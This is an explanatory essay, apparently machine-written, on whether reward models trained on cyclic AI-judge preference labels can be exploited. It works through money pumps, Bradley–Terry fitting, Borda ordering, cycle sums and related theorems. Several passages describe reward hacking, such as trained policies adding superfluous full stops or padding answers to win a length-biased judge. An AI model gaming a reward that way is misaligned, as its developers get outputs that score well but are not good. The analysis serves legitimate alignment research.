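# Exploitability of reward models trained on cyclic AI preference labels

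## How AI preference labels train a policy, and what a money pump is

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgments of another. The second model, called the AI judge, reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices serve as training labels. RLAIF developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the responses. A large part of its appeal is its lower cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one.

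The method does not guarantee that a judge's verdicts are consistent. Given three responses to the same prompt, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a preference cycle. No ranking can satisfy it, because the judge prefers one of the other responses to whichever is ranked first. Preferences are transitive if, whenever the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Transitive labels can be arranged in a single ranking.

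Combining people's preferences can produce a cycle even when no individual's preferences are cyclic. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three equally large groups of people. The first prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If a randomly chosen person compares A and B, there is a one-third chance that they belong to the first group and choose A. Otherwise they choose at random, so A wins two times in three. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. A single judge can also produce a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons, which is how *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains cycles in human preferences. How often AI judges do this is an empirical question.

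Philosophers have long argued that an agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it had at the start, but less money. In training, the policy (the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) might similarly learn to exploit the judge's cycles. Or the harm might be that cyclic labels do not determine a best response, and so give training no well-defined target.

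### From labels to a policy

The standard pipeline starts from the reference policy, a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. For each prompt, they sample two responses, usually from this model, and give both to the judge.

Lee and colleagues used versions of Google's PaLM 2 as judges. Their prompt ended just before the judge had to name the preferred response, and they recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". This produced a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. When they swapped the order of the two responses, the largest judge picked the same position again in 18% of cases and the smallest in 56%, so the judges often chose by position rather than content. To correct for this, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging guarantees that the probability of preferring A to B and the probability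 of preferring B to A add up to one, but the labels can still form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The next step compresses the labels into a scalar reward model, a model that gives each response one number. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to its later formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. For a prompt x with responses A and B, it sets

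P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward does not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the labelled pairs. With soft labels, the average includes both possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the judge gave it.

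Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its responses earn more reward. Left to itself this step tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on responses like those it has seen. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the notation of Raheja and Pochhi, the policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response that the policy produces, π_ref is the reference policy and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the responses the new policy produces and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they are under the new policy than under the reference.

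This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy, π_opt, gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. For any one prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

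The size of β determines how strongly the policy responds to differences in reward. Suppose the reference policy gives one response 10% of the time and its only alternative 90% of the time, and the reward model rates the rarer response one point higher. The optimal policy gives the rarer response 23% of the time with β = 1, 86% with β = 0.25, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can therefore determine what the policy says, whether or not that difference is justified.

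Real training only approaches this optimum. Lee and colleagues weighted reward and penalty at 0.95 and 0.05, which corresponds to a β of about 0.053 in the formula above, and ran eight passes over the prompts. They then chose among a few high-scoring checkpoints using a language model's verdicts and their own reading of a dozen outputs. Human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of the reference policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, and split evenly when they compared the two trained policies directly. Some of the advantage over the reference policy came from length, and correcting for it lowered the two figures to 59% and 61%.

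Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the solution formula to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. It then fits the policy to the labels in one step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO still assumes a single underlying score for each response and the Bradley–Terry link between scores and verdicts. Cycles could therefore affect DPO in the same ways they affect a scalar reward model.

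### The judge's verdict as the reward

Another route uses the judge's output as the reward during reinforcement learning. This route has two forms, which differ in the one respect that matters for cycles.

In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10. They average the ten possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. Because this pointwise judging gives each response its own number, the rewards cannot form a cycle. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from a reward-model pipeline with a judge of the same size 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length). Lee and colleagues suggest that distilling the judge into a reward model loses something, and that the reward model also goes stale because it learned from the initial policy's responses but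 scores those of a policy that has since changed.

Pairwise judging, by contrast, gives a response no fixed reward. In the method of Munos and colleagues, the current policy and an opponent policy each produce a response, and the current policy's reward is the probability that its response wins according to a preference model that reads both. In the three-group example, response A earns two thirds against B and one third against C. Training therefore preserves any cycle in the judge's preferences, and what the policy should do depends on its opponent. Munos and colleagues accept this and look instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

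### The money pump

Consider an agent that owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1. The agent values C more than A by over $1, so it pays. The trader then offers B in exchange for C and $1, and the agent pays again. Finally, the trader offers A in exchange for B and $1. The agent accepts, which leaves it with A again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

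*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates the money pump with job contracts. A candidate can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He chooses by prestige when the salaries are close, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But the $1,000 gap between full and assistant is too large for him to ignore, so he prefers assistant to full. If a dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers, three swaps return him to his original contract $60 poorer. The example is useful because each of his preferences makes some sense on its own.

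The money pump argument works only if an agent that strictly prefers one option to another would pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get the one it prefers. Gustafsson treats this as a requirement of rationality.

A more serious objection is that the agent in the story lacks foresight, considering each offer as though it were the last. Suppose it knows that exactly three offers are coming and reasons backward from the end. Once it holds B, it will pay to get A back. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with A and $3 less, while refusing means keeping C at a total cost of $1. The agent prefers C to A even at equal cost, so it will refuse the second swap. Knowing this, it accepts the first swap and then stops. It hasn't been exploited, because it has paid $1 for something it prefers to what it had.

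Defenders of the money pump concede this and change the sequence of offers. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, gives a decision problem in which backward reasoning itself leads the agent into a self-defeating course. He had presented a modified pump a year earlier. The simplest version to work through is what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to let it keep A for $1. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B for free. If it refuses again, the trader offers to swap A for C, also for free. Accepting either of the first two offers ends the trading.

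An agent with foresight reasons backward from the last offer. There it would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between B now and C later, and it prefers B. At the first offer, it is choosing between paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B, so it pays if A is worth over a dollar more to it than B. It knows that it could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but it also knows that it would not refuse all three. Gustafsson extends the sequence until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

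Much of the dispute since then concerns what the agent may assume about itself. Some foresight-proof pumps work only if the agent keeps trusting its future rationality after making an irrational move, and that trust may not be justified. Rabinowicz's centipede and the Upfront Money Pump do not need this assumption. In Gustafsson's version, this is because the move that backward reasoning recommends ends the game at once. Another way out is to say that the agent cares how it got things, so that "A minus a dollar, when A was free" is a different and worse outcome than plain A minus a dollar. Gustafsson replies that if agents may distinguish outcomes this finely without restriction, any sequence of choices counts as consistent, and the requirement to avoid cyclic preferences rules nothing out.

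Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational because in some possible situation the agent would pay for what it could have had free. The argument holds even if nobody ever sets up that situation, but in training, whether it arises is the main question. The pump needs someone who chooses the offers, an agent whose preferences stay fixed while it trades, a holding that changes hands, and something of value that the agent gives up in each trade. It is far from obvious what in a training run would correspond to these.

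### Three things "exploitable" can mean

Writers on preference learning use the word "exploit" in at least three different senses. A money pump exploits the holder of the cyclic preferences, leaving it worse off by its own standards, since it too would rather have A than A minus $3. This particular pump works only if the preferences contain a cycle.

Reward hacking, the more familiar worry, occurs when a policy earns a high score with outputs that are not good by the standard the developers intended. Liu and colleagues distinguish the learned reward from the true utility, which nobody observes directly. A reward model can be accurate on average over the labelled pairs and still fail, because optimisation pushes the policy towards responses for which the learned reward overstates the utility, and these may be rare or absent in the data. Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies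 often ended summaries with superfluous full stops and spaces, which they attributed to possible reward hacking and removed before showing the summaries to human raters. Reward hacking does not require a preference cycle. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer of two responses has transitive preferences, but a policy can still hack it by padding.

Game theorists use "exploitability" in yet another sense, for the highest rate at which some other policy wins against a given policy under the judge, which is more clearly called beatability. In the three-group example, a policy that always answers A has a beatability of two thirds, because a policy that always answers C wins that often. Always answering B or always answering C is no less beatable. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has a beatability of one half, the lowest possible, because every response wins against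 it half the time. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, measure the same property with the duality gap: the best score any opponent can get against the policy, minus the policy's score against its worst opponent. If the game has no penalty terms, the gap is twice the beatability minus one, so it is one third for the policy that always answers A and zero for the even mixture. Cai and colleagues call a policy with a small gap "only weakly exploitable".

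Beatability does not require a cycle either. Under a transitive judge, any policy that gives second-rate responses loses to one that gives better ones. With a cycle at the top, every policy committed to a single response is beatable, however well it chooses. A policy that loses these comparisons also doesn't give up anything like what a pumped agent gives up. A beatability of two thirds means only that the judge prefers some rival policy.

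A judge that always prefers the longer response has no cycles, so the classical money pump fails against it, and a policy that always gives the longest possible answer is unbeatable. That policy may also be worthless, which would make the judge extremely hackable. A second judge might put three responses in a cycle even though they are equally good by the intended standard. Every policy that sticks to one of these responses is beatable, and if the judge were an agent with money, a trader could pump it. But no policy can do harm by choosing among the three, because they are equally good. Showing that a judge has cycles therefore does not show that a policy can hack it, and a case of reward hacking is not evidence that cycles caused it.

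### A reward model has no cycles

In the standard pipeline, the policy is trained on the reward model's scores rather than directly on the judge's labels. A scalar reward model gives each response a single number, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C, even if the judge preferred C in every comparison with A. Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n responses, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters to fit them. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 parameters. The labels can therefore contain much information that the scores cannot represent, including cycles.

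A trader could not money-pump the reward model, because it would always decline one of the three swaps. Its training labels were cyclic, however, and it still had to rank some response highest. Munos and colleagues show that the fitted reward depends on which policy generated the responses for comparison. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper on preference optimisation as a sequential game, connects this dependence to cycles. It treats scores of the Bradley–Terry type as unable to express cycles, so the best policy comes to depend on how the developers sampled the training data. The reward model's ranking would then depend partly on which pairs the judge happened to see.

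## What a reward model learns from cyclic labels: the mathematical results

A scalar reward model trained on cyclic labels must get at least one comparison wrong. Which one depends on how often the judge compared each pair.

### The cycle sum

Return to the three-group example, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The odds of A beating B are 2 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds (the log-odds) is log 2, or 0.693. In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a comparison equal the difference between the two rewards. A perfect fit would therefore need

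r(A) − r(B) = 0.693, r(B) − r(C) = 0.693 and r(C) − r(A) = 0.693.

Adding the three equations gives zero on the left, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The right side adds up to 2.079, so no rewards can satisfy all three. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* and call the total on the right the cycle sum.

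Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that some Bradley–Terry reward exactly reproduces all the win probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. The result assumes that a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other and that no comparison has a certain outcome. The addition above shows that the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because we can set one response's reward to zero and every other response's reward to the total of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from the first response to it. If every loop adds up to zero, any two chains between the same responses have the same total, so these rewards fit every comparison.

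When all 45 pairs of ten responses are compared, the labels must satisfy 36 independent loop conditions for a reward to fit them. But in the standard pipeline the judge compares only two responses per prompt. A single comparison can't form a loop, so some reward always fits it. A judge can therefore be cyclic without any one prompt's labels containing a cycle. The cycle still matters because the reward model must score new responses using what it learned from similar comparisons on other prompts, and those comparisons can form loops.

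### One cycle, three possible winners

Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to the labels in the example. The best fit is unique, apart from a constant added to every reward. At the best fit, the derivative of the training objective is zero, which means that the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number.

Suppose first that the judge compares all three pairs equally often. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one of the other responses and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal rewards predict this same overall win rate, so they are the best fit. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for every response, and training returns the reference policy.

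Now let A–B and B–C each make up 45% of the comparisons and C–A the remaining 10%. Write x for r(A) − r(B) and y for r(B) − r(C). Out of 100 comparisons, B wins 15 of its 45 against A and 30 of its 45 against C, for a total of 45. The model predicts 45(1 − σ(x)) + 45σ(y) wins for B, which equals 45 only if x = y. Response A wins 30 of its 45 against B and 3.33 of its 10 against C, so

45σ(x) + 10σ(2x) = 33.33.

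The solution is x ≈ 0.367, which makes the left side 26.58 + 6.75 = 33.33. Response A gets the highest reward, B scores 0.367 lower, and C scores another 0.367 below B. The fitted model gives A a 68% chance of beating C, although the judge picks C over A 67% of the time. An error on the rare pair adds little to the total loss, so the best fit has its largest error there.

With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the trained policy's probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(3.67), 1 and exp(−3.67). That gives A 97.4%, B 2.5% and C less than 0.1%. A rival that always answers C beats this policy about 66% of the time (0.974 × 2/3 + 0.025 × 1/3, plus a negligible term for when both answer C).

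By symmetry, making a different pair the rare one puts a different response on top. The judge's preferences are the same in every row of this table:

| Share of A–B, B–C, C–A | Rewards of A, B, C | Policy with β = 0.1 | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0, 0, 0 | One third each | None (all win 50%) |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.37, 0, −0.37 | A 97% | C wins 66% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.37, 0.37, 0 | B 97% | A wins 66% |
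| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0, −0.37, 0.37 | C 97% | B wins 66% |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 0.035, 0, −0.035 | A 45%, B 32%, C 23% | C wins 52% |

The last row shows that a mild imbalance has little effect when β is 0.1. But when β is 0.01, the same gaps of 0.035 again give A 97%.

The judge also doesn't prefer the trained policy to the uniform reference policy, because each response in this cycle, and every mixture of them, beats the reference policy exactly half the time. In the 45/45/10 case, training raises the average reward from 0 to 0.36. The reward model predicts that the trained policy will beat the reference policy 59% of the time, but the judge would choose it 50% of the time.

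### Which response comes first in general

The tie under equal comparison is one case of a broader result. When the judge compares every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning each response's average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in 2024, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on it.

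The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, a response's actual wins equal its predicted wins against all the others. If we add to both totals an imaginary comparison of the response with itself, worth half a win, the predicted total for a response with reward s becomes the sum of σ(s − r(j)) over all responses j. This sum is the same increasing function of s for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

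The argument requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. Comparing all pairs equally often ensures this, as does drawing both responses independently from one policy, which is the standard pipeline. With independent draws, the relevant score is a response's win rate against the sampling policy. The 45/45/10 split can arise this way if the sampling policy answers B 69% of the time and A and C about 15% each, and the developers discard pairs of identical responses. Response A leads because it beats the most common response. If the developers then collected fresh labels from the trained policy, which mostly answers A, the next reward model would put C first.

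Borda ordering can fail to rank the majority's choice first, even when that choice is clear. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other options, in this case three people out of five. But all five prefer red to green, and with two points for a first place and one for a second, red comes first with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2.

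Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They sampled 2,048 comparisons from such a population, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a policy on its scores. The policy answered red almost every time. When they removed green, which nobody ranked first, and kept everyone's preference between red and blue the same, the policy switched to blue.

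Maura-Rivero and colleagues also ran the method on a population with cyclic preferences, in which each colour beats the next one two-thirds of the time. Because the Borda scores tie, the policy should have stayed where it started. Instead, it ended up choosing a single colour with probability one (green in the run they show), while a policy trained by self-play on the pairwise preferences chose each colour about a third of the time. They attribute the collapse to a single colour to randomness in training, which leaves one option with a slightly higher reward. We estimate that with 2,048 randomly drawn comparisons and a separately fitted score for each colour, chance alone gives the gap between two fitted rewards a standard deviation of about 0.06. At β = 0.01, a gap of that size multiplies the odds between two colours by about 400.

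A 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues seems to show the opposite. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, RLHF does put a Condorcet winner first if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is plausible because, when each pair gets one all-or-nothing label, a response that beats every other has the most wins possible and so the highest Borda score. Red overtook blue in the colour example only because the labels recorded that red's victory over green was unanimous and blue's victories were narrow. Using one label per pair removes these margins, but three labels can still form a cycle, in which case each response has one win and the scores tie as before.

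For an AI judge, which of these two results applies depends partly on the label format. The soft labels that Lee and colleagues used keep the margins, so a reward model trained on them follows the Borda order with margins included. Using one hard verdict per pair is closer to the setting of Xiao and colleagues.

### A wrong ranking without a preference cycle

In the colour example, the reward model missed the majority favourite although the majority preferences contained no cycle. Xing gives a cleaner example, in which the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. In one version of the numbers, the labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority prefers the option with the higher true reward in every pair. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, so the cycle sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, nearly as large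 as the 2.08 in the cyclic example.

When every pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives C a reward of 0, A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11. The reward model ranks B above A, although the labellers correctly prefer A, because B has the higher Borda score. B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%, because B beats C by such a wide margin.

A non-zero cycle sum is a much weaker condition than a preference cycle. It makes the fitted reward depend on which pairs the judge compared, even if the majority preferences don't form a cycle. If all cycle sums are zero, every mix of comparisons that links the responses recovers the same reward. In a preference cycle, no response is preferred to all the others in the loop, so there is also no correct winner for the reward model to identify.

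Xing attributes the uneven log-odds to limited attention. A comparison can be close to 50–50 because the responses are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. In his model, the log-odds equal the true difference in reward times an attention factor, plus a default tendency unrelated to quality. If the attention factor is the same for all pairs and there is no default tendency, the labels only rescale the true rewards, and the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks responses correctly. If the attention factor varies from pair to pair, cycle sums are generally nonzero.

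A default can also be consistent. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus to any response in a familiar format. The bonus is itself a score, so it cancels around every loop, and the reward model learns it without error. A policy can then hack the reward by adopting the format, even though every cycle sum is zero.

More labels of the same kind do not distinguish between these possibilities. Xing proves that any reward can reproduce the observed win rates under some choice of attention factors and defaults. Only restrictions on attention and defaults, or evidence other than the labels, can narrow down the true reward.

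Xing also shows that when the log-odds are small, the fit amounts to splitting them into a part that comes from scores and a remainder that runs in loops, then keeping only the scores. The split uses least squares, weighted by how often the judge compared each pair. In the 45/45/10 example, this approximation gives gaps of 0.373, close to the exact 0.367.

Comparing every pair equally often only partly fixes the fit. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that this design recovers the score part when each comparison yields a margin on a numerical scale. It does not guarantee this for win–loss data, because the logistic function maps score differences to win probabilities nonlinearly. In Xing's example, B leads A by 0.27 in the score part of the log-odds but by 0.12 in the exact Bradley–Terry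 fit.

Discarding the looping part makes predictions less accurate. When the log-odds are small, the best scalar reward has a higher log loss than a model that uses the true win rates, by about one eighth of the weighted mean square of the looping part. In the example with equal comparison, the looping part is 0.693 for every pair, so this approximation gives an extra loss of 0.060 nats per comparison. The exact figure is 0.057 nats, or 0.082 bits.

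Xing measured this loss in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. The items are whole models, so a cycle means that model A tends to beat model B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce some of this. In 2,000 simulated data sets without true cycles, the average was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations had a share as high as the real data.

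The effect is therefore probably real, but it is small. The best scalar fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing's rough correction for noise reduces that to 0.0013. The worked example loses 24 times the uncorrected amount. No single triangle of models stood out, and when Xing counted ties as half a win, the excess was no longer significant at the 5% level. The votes also mix many people and prompts, so they cannot show that any one evaluator has cyclic preferences.

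### How likely a cycle is among many responses

A reward model may not need to match exact win rates. It may only need to rank A above B whenever most labellers prefer A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair splits exactly evenly, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking sets of three is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

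Xing's example meets this weaker condition, since the rewards 2, 1 and 0 agree with every majority, but Bradley–Terry fitting with equal comparison does not find them. Liu and colleagues' theorem is about what some scalar reward could represent, and the usual training method may miss a suitable reward that exists.

They then ask how likely a cycle is. In their model, each labeller has a strict ranking of all the responses, so no individual is inconsistent, and the rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A second version uses weights to let some responses be better than others, and the result still holds, with different constants, if the weights stay within fixed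 bounds. The probability approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, although Dong and colleagues describe the result as being about a growing number of labellers.

A rough calculation shows where the exponential comes from. If three labellers each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings give a cycle, or 1 in 18. If the n responses are divided into separate groups of three, each group has an independent 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, so the probability that no group contains one is (17/18)^(n/3). This is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300.

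The result implies little about any particular comparison. By the same calculation, when three labellers rank at random, 17 out of 18 sets of three responses have no cycle, however many responses there are. A cycle somewhere among 300 responses need not involve any response that a policy is likely to produce. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first three form a cycle, but the fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The fourth also has the highest Borda score, so if every pair were compared equally often, a reward model would rank it first despite the cycle.

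Under the same assumptions, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists (a response that a majority prefers to each of the others) shrinks as the number of responses n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labellers and close to 1/n with many. For large n there is usually no such response. This result depends on the doubtful assumption that the weights stay within fixed bounds as n grows, which means that more and more of the best responses are of similar quality. That may be reasonable for prompts that ask for an opinion or a poem, but it fits arithmetic questions badly.

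### Features that hide a cycle

So far each response has had its own score. In a real reward model, a language model turns the prompt and the response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer turns that into a reward. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward.

To study how this affects cycles, Dong and colleagues start from the excess loss, which is how much a reward model's training loss exceeds that of a model that predicts every win probability correctly. For a given embedding, they replace each win probability with its average over all the pairs that the embedding does not distinguish. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss is the divergence between the true probabilities and these averages, and the agreement cost is the divergence between the averages and the reward model's predictions.

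Their version of the worked example gives each response two features: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. With both features, the embedding distinguishes all three responses, so the cycle is fully visible. The embedding loss is zero and the whole excess is agreement cost. With only the first feature, A and C are identical. A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so their averaged probability of beating B is one half. The cycle is no longer visible, and the agreement cost is zero.

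Dropping a feature moves the error from one category to the other but doesn't change the total. In both cases the best rewards are equal, every prediction is 50%, and the excess loss is 0.057 for each comparison of different responses.

For the general case, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P.

Here e is the mean squared difference between the true and the averaged win probabilities. P is a weighted share of the triples that form a cycle in which every win rate is at least δ above one half, and ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). In the worked example with both features, e is zero, δ is 1/6 and ℓ is 0.693. Three independent draws give three different responses 2/9 of the time, and each such triple has a weight of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so P is 4/81 and the bound is 0.012. When pairs are also drawn independently, a third of them match a response with itself and add nothing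 to the excess. The true excess is then 0.038, about three times the lower bound.

As the embedding gets richer, e can only fall, while the guaranteed amount of visible cycling can only rise. Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest embedding may fit worse than an intermediate one. But they also assume that richer embeddings keep every distinction that poorer ones make. Any reward function available with the poorer embedding is therefore available with the richer one, so the best achievable loss on the same comparisons cannot get worse. If a measured total does rise with richer features, part of the cause must be a final layer that falls short of the best fit or the theorem's limit on the size of reward gaps, because cycles alone cannot produce the rise.

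Their experiments used synthetic data and three sets of human preferences. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which they converted into pairwise preferences for each person. Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of dialogue responses. They embedded the items with ready-made text encoders and fitted one score to each group of items that shared an embedding. As the embedding dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension on synthetic data, Jester and Sushi, but they say only that this may be true on MT-Bench. They plot these results as curves and don't report the numerical values.

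None of these tests involved an AI judge or trained a policy. Dong and colleagues also extend the split to DPO, where the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, but in those experiments they kept the policy fixed and only measured its implied rewards. The tests support the account of how features expose or conceal disagreement, but they don't show whether the disagreement made any model's answers worse.

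Dong and colleagues also analyse repeated training, in which the policy shifts towards high-reward responses, the judge labels new samples, and the developers refit both the embedding and the reward. They prove that nothing in this process makes cycles less common from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the responses that the policy still produces have the same reward. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data, with an initial embedding that made no distinctions.

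They call such a resting point degenerate, because the reward no longer ranks anything. But a policy that has settled on the one best response also fits this description, since a single response has a single reward, so the condition does not distinguish a healthy outcome from a failed one. A cycle at the top differs from the healthy case because, whichever response the process settles on, the judge prefers another.

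### From many labellers to one judge with several criteria

Most of these results were written with human labellers in mind. Whether a result also applies to an AI judge, which is a single system, depends on the assumptions its proof uses.

The algebra requires only that the two win probabilities for each pair add up to one, as they do when developers average a judge's answers over both orders. The cycle criterion, the Borda ordering and the split into embedding loss and agreement cost therefore hold unchanged for an AI judge, as they would for any labeler that meets this condition, even one that chooses at random.

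How cycles arise is another matter. An AI judge may weigh several criteria, and these can play the part of the labellers. Suppose that accuracy ranks the responses A, B, C, that clarity ranks them B, C, A, and that brevity ranks them C, A, B. What happens next depends on how the judge combines the three:

- If it picks one criterion at random for each comparison, A beats B on accuracy and brevity but not on clarity, and so wins two times in three. The other two pairs work the same way, which reproduces the worked example exactly.
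- If it prefers whichever response is better on most criteria, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. The cycle is now certain in every comparison. The log-odds are infinite, but equal comparison still leaves the three rewards tied.
- If it adds up points with fixed weights, each response has a total, and no cycle is possible. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, all three responses have six points and tie.

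A judge that adds up points can still produce cycles if the weights shift from pair to pair. The weights shift this way for Gustafsson's job candidate, who ignores salary unless the gap is large enough, and Xing's attention factors have the same effect. Xing has some direct evidence that such factors vary among people. In an experiment by other researchers, 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and their sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six. But for a single AI judge to produce cycles this way, its sensitivity would have to vary between pairs. For example, it might notice a factual error easily in a short answer and miss it in a long one.

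The probabilities that Liu and colleagues calculate do not apply to an AI judge. Their theorem needs at least three labellers who draw their rankings independently, and it assumes that each labeller's own ranking is transitive. If the judge counts as one labeller, that assumption rules out cycles. If its criteria count as the labellers, they are few and not chosen at random. They also tend to agree, since a clear answer is often also an accurate one, and agreement makes cycles rarer. The result that cycles are nearly certain for large n holds for independent random rankings, so only measurement can show how often a given judge produces cycles.

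### No pump inside the reward model

An agent that trades according to the fitted rewards will always refuse one of the three swaps. In the 45/45/10 case, if one unit of reward is worth one unit of money, the agent will pay up to 0.367 each to swap C for B and then B for A, but nothing to swap A for C. Trading then stops, and the agent has paid no more than its gain is worth to it.

A trader could exploit the judge's preferences, but in the standard pipeline the judge finishes labeling before the policy starts to learn, so the policy never has a chance to trade with it. The policy receives only a ranking, which, when there is a cycle, depends on which pairs were compared as well as on the judge's preferences. The training target is ill-defined in the sense that the judge's preferences alone do not determine a best solution to the training objective, although any one set of comparisons does.

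An ill-defined target need not be harmful, since the responses in a cycle may be equally good by the intended standard. If one of them is worse, chance in sampling could make it the policy's usual answer, and the reward model would score the change as an improvement. The theorems do not establish how large the cycle sums of actual AI judges are, or whether labels with cycles make a trained policy worse than equally noisy labels without them. The results on fitted rewards also do not cover methods that use the judge's own comparisons as the reward during training. Even in the repeated training that Dong and colleagues analyse, the policy learns from a fitted reward, and the judge only labels new samples between rounds.

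## When a cyclic judge can be exploited in a loop: arguments and demonstrations

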